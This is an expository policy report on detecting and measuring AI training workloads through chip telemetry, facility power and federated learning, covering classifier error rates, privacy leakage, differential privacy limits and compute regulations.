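After training on examples from eight chip models, the classifier correctly labelled at least 99.4% of undisguised work on the ninth, but its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50% when its examples came from a single consumer chip. A regulator would therefore need examples from a range of hardware.

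No run used more than eight chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands. The collection also lacked some common cloud work, including data processing and services that answer many users at once. Such work could make up much of what a provider's customers run, so its absence matters for the false-positive rate.

Gargiulo and Kulp used an external sensor instead of the chip's own readings. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their random forest classified recordings as training, serving or non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though its training data included no recordings of the models used in the test. Accuracy was still about 95% at about 38,000 measurements a second, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

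However, the serving recordings covered only the reading of prompts and left out the writing of answers, which takes up much of a real service's time.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp still worked on new recordings of a small language model, made with the same type of chip and probe. One classifier labelled every window of ordinary prompt-reading as training. The other, built from fewer examples, did so for only 2.4% of windows, and a regulator could not have predicted this difference from the classifiers alone.

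Kimpson's own approach needs no examples of training. It learns what a customer's declared work looks like and flags anything else. After learning from a chip that was idle, reading prompts or writing answers, it flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training and wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was writing answers. The method depends on complete and recent examples. When its examples left out prompt-reading, it flagged all prompt-reading. A version that learned from a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of answer-writing on other days.

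A flag from this method means only that the work was undeclared, and non-AI work triggered flags almost continuously. The method could check whether a customer's declaration is accurate, but it could not distinguish AI training from other undeclared work.

Building-level sensors would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that searches a facility's power draw for the one-second cycle that training produces. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They used simulations because companies keep facility-scale measurements private. One job used 90% of the peak AI power in these simulations, and training would be harder to detect in a building shared by hundreds of customers.

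The meter also has to take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to a third. Even a suitable meter would respond to some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, if that work repeated at a similar pace.

### When nobody trusts the machine

A chip's owner may control the software that reports its telemetry, and might tamper with the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signals that would still be useful in that case. An outsider sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else.

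One puzzle is to multiply large matrices, which uses the same circuits as AI models. On an H100, the delay grew with the size of the language model running alongside. Another test stores 60 gigabytes of random data in the chip's memory and, at unpredictable times, requires a result that depends on that data. If a large model has pushed some of the data into the server's main memory, the result arrives late. In a direct comparison, the difference was more than 350 milliseconds.

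These tests show that a chip is working or that its memory is full, which could help a regulator count the chips in use, but they don't show whether a chip is training a model or doing other work. Monfared and colleagues did not measure the tests' false-positive or false-negative rates. Repeated puzzles also use electricity and slow down real work, and the memory test occupies space that customers would otherwise pay for.

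### What the readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry contains no code, training data or model weights, which is why they call it privacy-preserving. A determined reader can still infer a good deal from the readings.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released readings of processor use, memory use and temperature from jobs running ten known neural networks. Classifiers built on these data have distinguished the ten architectures with 95% accuracy. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that identify a network's architecture from the power readings in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses the same kind of reading. A provider that shared raw telemetry could therefore reveal a network's architecture, which can be a trade secret, as well as the type of work.

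Faster sensors close to the chip may reveal more. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) infers a network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. *Kraken* (2026) investigates how an attacker could extract a customised model's weights from radio emissions, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) looks for users' prompts and the model's answers in the electromagnetic signals of small devices. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second may therefore be a greater privacy risk than a sensor that takes one a second, which is far too coarse to be an obvious way to recover prompts.

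The privacy claim therefore covers only content. It sets no limit, such as differential privacy's ε, on what somebody could learn by combining the readings with outside knowledge. The survey suggests adding noise to power readings or restricting how often users can take them, but either measure could also make training harder to recognise.

The label is also sensitive, because competitors could use it to see when a customer is training a model. The safest arrangement is for the provider to run the classifier, keep the readings and labels to itself, and contribute only its total training hours to an encrypted sum.

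### Most flags can be wrong

An accuracy of 98.2% sounds high enough to act on, but the reliability of a flag also depends on how common training is. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are training, and Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to each workload. (They measured the rates on 30-second windows, so this is a simplification.)

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
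|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other work | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| All workloads | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

The classifier finds nearly all the training, but only 99 of its 402 flags are correct, so a regulator who accused every flagged customer would be wrong about three times out of four. In the original experiment, 97% of flags were correct because a little over half of the windows contained training.

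Even if recall stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1% before half the flags were right. A provider could do better by first using its billing records to find jobs on thousands of linked chips, then applying the classifier only to those. If half of those jobs were training, about 97% of flags would be right at the reported error rates, but nobody has yet measured the error rates on jobs of that size.

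### Recovering the total

A regulator that wants to know only how much training takes place can correct for the errors. If s is the true share of training, the classifier flags the share

flagged share = recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0402 − 0.0306) / (0.989 − 0.0306), or 1.0%, the true share. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the classifier's errors are independent of one another, random variation alone would leave the estimate between about 0.65% and 1.35% in 95% of cases. A regulator can therefore estimate a total from imperfect labels, even though they would be poor evidence against any one customer.

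The correction works only if the error rates in the field match the reported ones. The next table shows what happens if the regulator assumes the reported 3.06% false-positive rate but the actual rate is different.

| True share of training | Real false-positive rate | Estimated share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | −0.1% |
| 1% | 3.06% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2% | 39.3% |
| 40% | 3.06% | 40.0% |
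| 40% | 4% | 40.6% |

When training is rare, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate can double the estimated share of training or make it negative, though the same error hardly matters when training is common. This favours measuring training as a share of accelerator-hours instead of workloads, because a few big training runs can use much of a provider's capacity.

Errors can also cluster in one type of workload. Suppose 990 of the 9,900 non-training workloads only read prompts, and the classifier flags all of them as training, as one did in Kimpson's test. The estimated share of training would then be 11% instead of 1%. Adding more workloads would not correct the estimate, because the classifier would keep flagging the ones that only read prompts.

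For a total in accelerator-hours, the provider would weight each label by the hours billed. It shouldn't estimate the amount of computation from power readings, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a worst case from measurements on A100 chips, in which a power record could not rule out undeclared computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format.

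Weighting by hours makes mistakes about large customers more serious. In the invented market, each of the five largest customers uses 120 million of the industry's 1,000 million hours. If the classifier mislabeled one such customer's serving as training, the corrected total would be 125 million hours too high, and thousands of correct labels on small workloads would not offset the error. A provider should confirm the labels of its largest workloads individually, for example by asking the customers, and use the statistical correction for the rest.

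Providers would also have to measure the error rates on their own hardware. They could run known training jobs to estimate recall and sample other work, with customers' permission, to estimate the false-positive rate. The sample would have to resemble what customers run. Kimpson recommends testing monitors on known training and permitted work that was not used to develop them. Providers would have to repeat the tests as chips, models and software change.

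## Training a shared detector with federated learning

A detector recognises only the kinds of hardware and work it was trained on, and no provider has all of them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier handled an unfamiliar chip after training on eight others, but in practice those eight might sit in several companies' data centres. Pooling the telemetry would solve this but could expose customers' trade secrets. Federated learning trains one detector on all the telemetry while each provider keeps its own data.

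McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed federated learning at Google for phones, which hold photos and typed messages that users may not want a company to collect. They described their algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

### One round of training

A coordinator, which could be the regulator or a contractor, chooses a design for the model, such as a small neural network, and sends every provider an identical copy. All copies start with the same parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Each provider runs its copy on its own telemetry, compares the predictions with labels showing which windows really were training, and changes the parameters to reduce the errors. It may go through its data several times. It then returns the new parameters, and the coordinator averages them:

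new parameters = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters from provider k, nₖ for the number of examples it used, and n for the total number of examples across all providers. The coordinator sends out the average, and the next round begins. A provider's update is the change it makes to the parameters in one round.

In the invented market, suppose each provider has examples in proportion to its accelerator-hours, so provider A has a weight of 0.40 and provider F a weight of 0.04. One parameter starts the round at 0.50, and providers A to F return values of 0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.90. The weighted average is 0.533. F returned the largest change, but it moved the average by only 0.016. If F is the only provider with a certain type of chip, the detector will learn about that chip slowly. Equal weights would give an average of 0.55 and count F as much as A.

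The identical starting point matters because two networks can learn the same task with very different parameters, and averaging those parameters may produce a useless network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognize handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the pair had started from different random parameters, but did better on the full dataset than either original network when the pair had started from the same ones.

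The averaging weights can be sensitive too, since a provider's number of examples is a clue to its size. Providers could hide them with secure aggregation. Each would submit its number of examples and its parameters multiplied by that number. The coordinator would see only the totals, and would divide the total of the multiplied parameters by the total number of examples.

### What the regulator gets

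The regulator ends up with a detector trained on readings from every provider's hardware, without access to any provider's records. The detector's parameters describe what training looks like in the readings, but nobody can work out from them how many chips were training last month. For the regulator to learn that number, each provider would have to run the finished detector on its own workloads and contribute its training hours to an encrypted sum.

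That last step is federated analytics, which collects statistics. Talwar and colleagues distinguish it from federated learning, which trains models. A regulator can use analytics alone to answer questions about total capacity, overall use and sales by region, because providers already have the figures. It needs a detector only for questions about the type of work, and only when it doubts what customers and providers declare.

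Training a shared detector may not require federated learning. Rahman and Tajdari produced all their examples by running known workloads themselves, which took about 117 accelerator-hours. A regulator could do the same on rented chips, at a trivial cost by industry standards, and give every provider the finished detector. Federated learning is worthwhile only if real customers' workloads differ from these staged ones in ways that affect the detector's accuracy. They may well differ, because the staged collection left out large runs and some common cloud work.

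### Where the labels come from

McMahan and colleagues chose tasks where the labels come from what users do. When a keyboard app predicts the next word, for example, the word the user then types is the label. A compute provider has no such labels, because it normally cannot see what its customers run.

Providers could label three kinds of workload with some confidence: their own, which at companies such as Google and Microsoft include a lot of AI; runs they stage; and workloads that customers agree to declare. These labels would leave out customers who prefer not to declare their workloads, and a regulator is most likely to need the detector for those customers.

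Using an existing classifier to label the remaining data would teach the new detector the old one's errors. If the old classifier mistakes prompt processing for training, every provider will send updates that repeat the error, and averaging them will not remove it.

### Different chips and different customers

Federated averaging also assumes that every provider feeds the model the same kinds of readings. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips and list Google's and Amazon's own designs among the hardware that future work should cover. Those chips may report different readings. The providers could restrict the detector to readings that all chips share, such as power and temperature, and accept some loss of accuracy. Or they could train a separate detector for each family of chips, but federated learning would add nothing for a family that only one company uses.

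Providers also have different customers. One that mainly serves finished models has few examples of training, so its updates push the shared model towards classifying workloads as "not training". McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging tolerated such uneven data in their experiments, but they warn that averaging neural networks could in principle produce an arbitrarily bad model. A regulator should ask for separate error rates for each provider, because in the invented market a detector that worked perfectly on providers A to E and failed completely on F would still have an hours-weighted accuracy of 96%.

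### Sharing trees instead of averages

The most accurate classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's study was a random forest, at 98.2%. Federated averaging can't train a random forest, because decision trees that apply different tests can't be meaningfully averaged. It could train logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the readings, but that model reached only 89.8% accuracy. A neural network might do better, but Rahman and Tajdari did not report results for one.

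*A Federated Random Forest Solution for Secure Distributed Machine Learning* (Cotorobai, Silva and Oliveira, 2025) describes another way to combine trees. Each organisation trains a forest on its own data. The coordinator then builds a combined forest by drawing trees at random from each one, in proportion to the organisation's weight. A combined forest of 400 trees for the invented market would contain 160 from provider A and 16 from provider F.

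Cotorobai and colleagues tested this on two sets of medical records. On records of 2,139 HIV patients, a single forest trained on all the data was 88.1% accurate. Accuracy was 87.9% when they split the data among three organisations and 80.9% with ten. Recall, the share of target cases found, fell much further, from 61% with the single forest to 24% with ten organisations. A detector of AI training with that recall would miss about three runs in four. The drop is probably partly because each of the ten organisations had only about 170 records to learn from, and compute providers would have far more.

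Boosted trees are a closer match to ordinary training. In this method, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost, a popular version, was 98.1% accurate on the telemetry, almost the same as the forest. To choose a question for a tree, XGBoost needs two sums over the examples on each side of a possible split. G is the sum of the corrections the examples call for, and H measures how strongly the loss responds to a correction. The value of the split is

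½ × [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

where L and R stand for the left and right sides, and λ and γ are settings that discourage needless splits. Only sums appear in the formula. The providers can therefore divide each reading into ranges, calculate G and H for every range, and add up their results by secure aggregation. If they all use the same ranges, they get the tree they would have got by pooling their data.

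### How an update reveals its data

Federated learning can expose a provider's telemetry even though the telemetry stays with the provider, because the update the provider shares depends on that data. Sometimes anyone who sees the update can calculate the data from it. Early descriptions of federated learning treated keeping data local as a privacy protection.

Suppose a logistic regression learns from one window, with an average power of 620 watts and 70 gigabytes of memory in use, and overestimates the probability of training by 0.2. The correction to each weight is proportional to the error times the reading, which gives 124 for power (0.2 × 620) and 14 for memory (0.2 × 70). The correction to the constant term is proportional to the error alone, 0.2. Dividing 124 and 14 by 0.2 recovers both readings exactly.

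With thousands of windows in an update, the same division gives only a weighted mixture of them. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu et al., 2026) shows how a dishonest coordinator can separate the mixture. Many neural networks contain units that respond only when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The coordinator gives a thousand such units the same weights but different thresholds, which cuts the data into slices. It subtracts the corrections for neighbouring units to isolate the records in the slice between their thresholds. It drops the empty slices and cuts the others more finely in the next round. An algebraic test shows when a slice holds exactly one record, so the coordinator knows which reconstructions are right.

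In one experiment on US census income data, the coordinator recovered all 2,048 of a participant's records in 11 rounds, with no false ones. The participant used a plain neural network and computed one update per round from all its data.

A provider could defend itself against this attack by checking the model it receives, since a thousand units with identical weights are easy to spot. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that participants can detect such manipulations. They studied a coordinator that follows the rules and only examines the updates, and found that it would probably fail to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned systems. They leave open whether that holds for other data. Telemetry features form a table of numbers, and the evidence for tables is less reassuring. In *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović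 and colleagues, 2022), a rule-following coordinator tried to rebuild 32 census records from federated averaging updates. It got between 73% and 81% of the values right, compared with 58% for guessing from typical values. Larger batches gave more protection on average, but even with 128 records the attack could pick out a quarter of the values and get more than 90% of those right.

Tree models leak data in a different way, because their split points come straight from the training data. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on boosted trees by a participant rather than the coordinator. All records start from the same prediction, so the sums in the first tree reveal how many records went down each branch. Later trees narrow the range of each value. Across five federated systems, the attacker correctly rebuilt 73% to 87% of the values in a set of stroke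 patients' records, where a number counted as correct if it was within about a third of a standard deviation of the true value. On the five most informative columns, the best result was 95.6%. The paper did not test random forests, but they also share their trees, so a federated forest may have a similar weakness.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model updates might contain sensitive information that the other provider could extract, and the project was not extended. The authority has since become more open to such methods when participants assess the risks properly.

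### What secure aggregation and noise repair

Secure aggregation hides each provider's update from the coordinator, but the coordinator still sees the total, which can reveal the underlying records. In the two tree-building systems that combine participants' sums this way, Di Gennaro and colleagues' attacker could no longer tell whose records it had rebuilt, but it rebuilt the combined dataset just as well. Increasing the number of participants from 3 to 30 made little difference. In compute monitoring, an attacker might still be able to tell whose records some of them are, because a record from a chip that only one provider uses identifies that provider.

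Differential privacy limits what anyone, including other participants, can learn from the shared model. For tree-building, substantial protection made the model much less useful. With a total ε of 200, Di Gennaro and colleagues' attack was 71% accurate, compared with 73% without differential privacy. An ε of 25 reduced the attack's accuracy to 54%, but it also reduced the model's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one from 81% to 61%, where random guessing would give 50%.

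Vero and colleagues found a better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy when they added noise to a neural network's updates. With a modest amount of noise, their attack did no better than guessing, and the model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Because they did not clip the updates, the noise provides no differential privacy guarantee, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

### Why six providers are too few

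To give a guarantee to whole providers, the coordinator or the aggregation servers would clip each update to a maximum length C, add the updates up, and add Gaussian noise to every parameter. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is called the noise multiplier. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so noise on d parameters has a typical length of z × C × √d. After division by the number of participants, N, the noise in the average compares with the longest possible average update, C, as follows:

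noise / largest possible signal = z × √d / N

With 10,000 parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise is about 17 times the largest possible signal when six providers take part, and 0.01 times that signal when there are 10,000 participants.

| Protected unit | Number of units | Parameters | Noise relative to largest possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 6 | 10,000 | 17 |
| Provider | 6 | 167 | 2.2 |
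| Provider | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Phone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Customer | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

A smaller model helps, but even a logistic regression on Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features, which has 167 parameters including the constant term, would receive more noise than signal.

More rounds would let some of the noise cancel out, but each round also weakens the privacy guarantee. If δ is 0.00001, one round at this noise level has an ε of about 4.4. Even if all six providers pushed the model in the same direction every round, the accumulated signal would match the accumulated noise only after about 280 rounds, when ε would be about 210.

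Systems for phones avoid this problem by using a small random sample of phones in each round and hiding which ones took part. Talwar and colleagues calculate that, for typical settings, sampling lowers ε from about 100 to about 1. Six providers are too few to sample this way, because leaving some out at random would remove much of the signal without reducing the noise.

Protecting customers is more promising than protecting providers. Each provider would calculate an update for each customer, clip that update to length C and add it to the provider's total. With 5,000 customers, each at only one provider, the noise is 2% of the largest possible signal. Providers would get no formal protection, which may be acceptable, since everybody knows they take part.

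This has the same drawback as clipping a published total, because the largest customers have little influence on the result. The five large customers in the invented market can together add at most 5C to the sum, while the noise has a length of about 100C. If frontier training runs have a pattern that no smaller job shares, the detector will hardly learn it. The regulator would have to supply examples of that pattern, either from staged runs or from large developers that agreed to provide them without this protection.

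### Corrupted updates

A provider could also spoil the shared model by mislabeling its data, accidentally or deliberately, or by sending an update that does not come from its data. A provider that develops its own AI has a motive to do this if it wants the detector to overlook certain kinds of training.

In a plain average, a large enough update outweighs all the others, so there is no limit to the damage it can do. Clipping prevents this by capping the size of each update, but one provider in six still has a sixth of the influence, or 40% in provider A's case if providers are weighted by size, whereas one phone in 10,000 has almost none. Valadi and colleagues cite a reassessment that found several attacks of this type much weaker under realistic conditions than in the original experiments. That finding should reassure a phone company more than a compute regulator, whose participants are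 few, well resourced and directly affected by the result.

*Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Stipcich et al., 2020) states that a method for combining updates has to withstand participants who are malicious or have poor data. A coordinator that can see all six updates can do this by comparing them, questioning a provider whose update points in an unusual direction, or using the median for each parameter instead of the average.

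Secure aggregation rules out these options because the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates. A range proof can show that a hidden update is no longer than the limit, but Talwar and colleagues point out that an update calculated from plausible false data is hard to tell from an honest one. The conflict between privacy and detecting sabotage is sharp with six providers. Their honest updates will also differ a good deal because they have different chips and customers, so even a coordinator that saw every update might struggle to tell sabotage from an unusual data centre.

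The most practical check is for the regulator to test each new version of the shared model on staged runs that no provider has seen. This would quickly reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it would detect a weakness confined to one type of workload only if the staged runs included that type, and it would not show which provider had caused the weakness. A program in a trusted execution environment could compare the providers' individual updates without showing them to anyone, provided all the participants trusted the chip.

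### Experience from financial crime

Banks face a similar problem. Each sees only its own customers' payments, the records are confidential, and criminals spread their transactions over many institutions. Public bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States launched a federated learning competition with $1.6 million in prizes. Vero and colleagues report that the organisers asked for privacy-preserving systems to detect financial fraud and to predict people's risk of infection. They therefore wanted protection beyond leaving the data where it was. Both tasks use tables of records, the kind of data that the attack by Vero and colleagues targets.

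The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran a larger experiment on detecting money laundering. Its report *Project Aurora* (2023) describes tests on synthetic payments that included complex laundering schemes. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the bank's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers compared what machine-learning models could detect using data from one institution, one country and several countries. They also compared central pools of protected data, federated learning and a mixture of the two.

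In tests on artificial data, collaborative analysis detected up to three times as much money laundering as the present approach, in which each institution works alone with fixed rules, and produced up to 80% fewer false positives. These figures do not measure federated learning by itself. The best results came from pooling encrypted or otherwise protected transactions across borders in one system and analysing the network of payments. The bank suggests federated learning where law or politics prevents such pooling, but warns that it might detect less. In a mixed arrangement, each country would pool its own protected data, and the countries would jointly train a model.

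The work has moved slowly from simulation towards practice. The bank announced a second phase on its *Project Aurora* page (2025), which aims for proofs of concept with real data and possibly a pilot. It asked for case studies that summer and planned a workshop in Stockholm for October. In another project, the bank has explored how to spot financial crime patterns in retail payment systems using minimal data.

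Aurora's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from connecting records across institutions. Training a shared detector with federated learning does not connect those records. Each provider would apply the detector only to its own workloads, so a training run split among four providers would still look like four modest jobs.

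## Finding one company or one training run

Regulators often want to find a particular training run, including one that a developer has split among several providers. Most compute rules that governments have adopted or proposed concern individual companies, so methods designed to hide individual companies are poorly suited to those rules.

### Rules that need names

The US executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models with potential for malicious use. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines the draft rule that followed in January 2024. Companies would have had to report that a training run had taken place, along with the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The draft covered large general-purpose models with capabilities that could aid cyberattacks,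 and left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models had those capabilities. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025, after the order was revoked.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training exceeds 10^25 operations (Article 51). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks (Article 52), and the Commission publishes a list of such models.

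A new US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre abroad that supplies a lot of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies after the chips arrive, and those that already do so have 90 days to get one. Exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Recommender systems for shops and social media are exempt.

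The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits it uses for each number. The earlier example chip, with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, scores 16,000 at 16 bits, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The export rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than the training thresholds do. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several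 sites.

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in California on 7 December 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports under their own names, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The state's emergency services office could also limit how much compute they use to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the office would adjust the limits every quarter.

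The bill, SB 27, is still a proposal. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January. In *RTFB*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill as a deliberate attempt to slow the growth of AI capabilities, but would have considered such a bill too risky a year ago.

An industry total would not help officials enforce any of these rules. Suppose California capped research and development at half of each lab's compute. If four of five equal-sized labs used 40% and the fifth used 80%, the industry-wide share would be 48%, which would show no violation. Under the bill, a lab could publish only percentages, which would reveal its priorities but not how many chips it had.

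### Why noise hides the run from the regulator too

Differential privacy can't supply names, because it limits how well anyone can detect the unit it protects. Suppose the unit is one customer, and the regulator uses some test on the published figures to decide whether that customer carried out a large run. Let S be the set of results that would raise an alarm. D₁ is the dataset with the customer's records, and D₀ is the same dataset without them. The test's false-positive rate, α, is the chance of an alarm when the records are absent:

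α = Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

By the definition of differential privacy, Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] is at most e^ε times Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]. Therefore

chance of detection ≤ e^ε × α

At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the regulator would detect the run at most 2.7% of the time. This limit is proven for every possible test, so better analysis of the published figures can't raise it.

Laplace noise reaches this limit exactly. Suppose the regulator receives a figure for one customer, with enough noise to hide up to 120 million accelerator-hours at ε = 1, which means a noise scale of 120 million hours. To keep false alarms at 1%, the regulator has to ignore every figure below 469 million hours, almost four times the most the customer could have used. If the customer did use 120 million hours, the noisy figure would exceed that threshold 2.7% of the time.

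If the regulator tested all 5,000 customers in the invented market this way, it would raise about 50 false alarms and have an 87% chance of missing all five large customers.

A larger ε raises the limit, but it also helps rivals who read the same figures. A second inequality matters at high values. It comes from applying the definition to the results that raise no alarm:

chance of detection ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α)

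The table uses whichever limit is lower and compares it with what a rival could learn.

| ε | Highest detection rate with 1% false alarms | Highest certainty for a rival who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The regulator needs an ε of about 4.5 to catch nine runs in ten, but a guarantee that weak would also allow a rival to become almost sure that a run took place. Publishing every month at ε = 1 has the same effect, because the monthly values add up to an ε of 12 over a year, which allows near-perfect detection.

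The limit applies only to the protected unit. If that unit is a customer, a rise caused by hundreds of customers in one region can still show up clearly in the total. Noisy totals can therefore provide the early warning Heim and Egan wanted, but can't identify the customers responsible.

### Protected customers and legitimate targets

One approach is to guarantee privacy to only some people. *Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides a population into protected people and legitimate targets, such as terrorists or carriers of an infectious disease. An agency searches a social network for targets, ranking people for investigation partly by how closely they are connected to targets it has already found. It adds noise to these rankings so that the list of targets it finds reveals little about any protected person's connections.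 The targets get no such guarantee.

For compute, the legal threshold could divide the two groups. A customer whose training exceeds 10^26 operations would be a target, and everyone else would be protected. If the regulator receives only the names of customers above the threshold, it learns only that each protected customer is below it, without any added noise.

The protection depends on a fixed threshold. In the model of Kearns and colleagues, the agency can find out whether someone is a target but can't redefine who counts as one. A regulator that could change the threshold might ask whether a customer had passed half the original level, then a quarter or three-quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. After ten such questions, it would know the customer's usage to within a thousandth of the original threshold.

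### An encrypted threshold test

Suppose a developer trains a model in three parts of 4 × 10^25 operations, each with a different provider. No part reaches 10^26, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26. The providers could discover this without showing anyone their customer lists.

Each provider converts the customer's verified identity into a code, using a common method so that the same customer gets the same code everywhere. It then works out how many operations the customer performed in a set period and splits the figure into random shares for two servers, as in an encrypted industry total. The servers add up their shares for each code and compare the hidden sum with 10^26 in a joint calculation that reveals only whether the sum is higher. If it is, the regulator receives the code and may ask the providers for the customer's name.

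Comparing is harder than adding, because each server holds a random-looking number that reveals nothing about the size of the sum. The servers have to work on shares of the sum's binary digits and exchange messages. Doing this once a month for 5,000 customers should still take little computation.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) suggests that providers protect privacy by reporting customer identifiers instead of legal names. If providers produced these identifiers with a public formula, anyone could run a list of known AI companies through it and match the results to the reported identifiers. The formula therefore needs a secret key, which several parties should hold jointly so that none of them can test names alone. A server that sees the same identifier from three providers still learns that one customer rents from all three.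 Providers could hide this by submitting a figure for every identifier in the market, with zeros for customers they don't serve.

The result can depend on the assumed utilisation. If the three parts come to 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40%, they come to only 9 × 10^25 at 30%, and the customer would stay anonymous. The law would have to set this percentage, or companies near the threshold would dispute their results.

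### Can a developer hide by splitting its run?

Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect compute structuring. They consider three tactics: splitting a run into consecutive jobs, spreading it across several sites at once, and disguising training as something else.

The argument rests on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run. The second is that these companies can measure each job's computation, memory use and network traffic without reading its content. The third is that they know who their customers are, and the fourth is that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The fifth is that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because its rivals would have moved ahead by the end of a run of three years or more.

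The proposed method first measures each job's total operations, operations per second, and traffic between servers. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if it exceeds the thresholds for all three measures. It counts as possible training if it exceeds any one of them. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the former American threshold, so that the method detects the parts of a training run that has been split up.

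The method then adds up each customer's training and possible training over every time interval. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. A customer is due for inspection if the sum passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. A run of 10^26 operations over three years would need about 2,600 of the example chips at 40% utilisation.

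Disguising a training run doesn't help much against this method. A developer can add fake internet traffic to make training look like a service for users, but this doesn't reduce the computation that training needs, so the total stays large. Splitting the run into consecutive jobs also fails because the method adds up their computation.

Parallel sites are harder to catch. After every step of ordinary training, chips exchange about as much data as the model contains, so developers keep the chips in one place. Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that cut this traffic by a factor of about 500, but with models of at most a billion parameters and only four servers of eight chips each. They expect the remaining traffic of a frontier run to be large and regular enough to notice, but acknowledge that the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts almost independently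 and combine them at the end.

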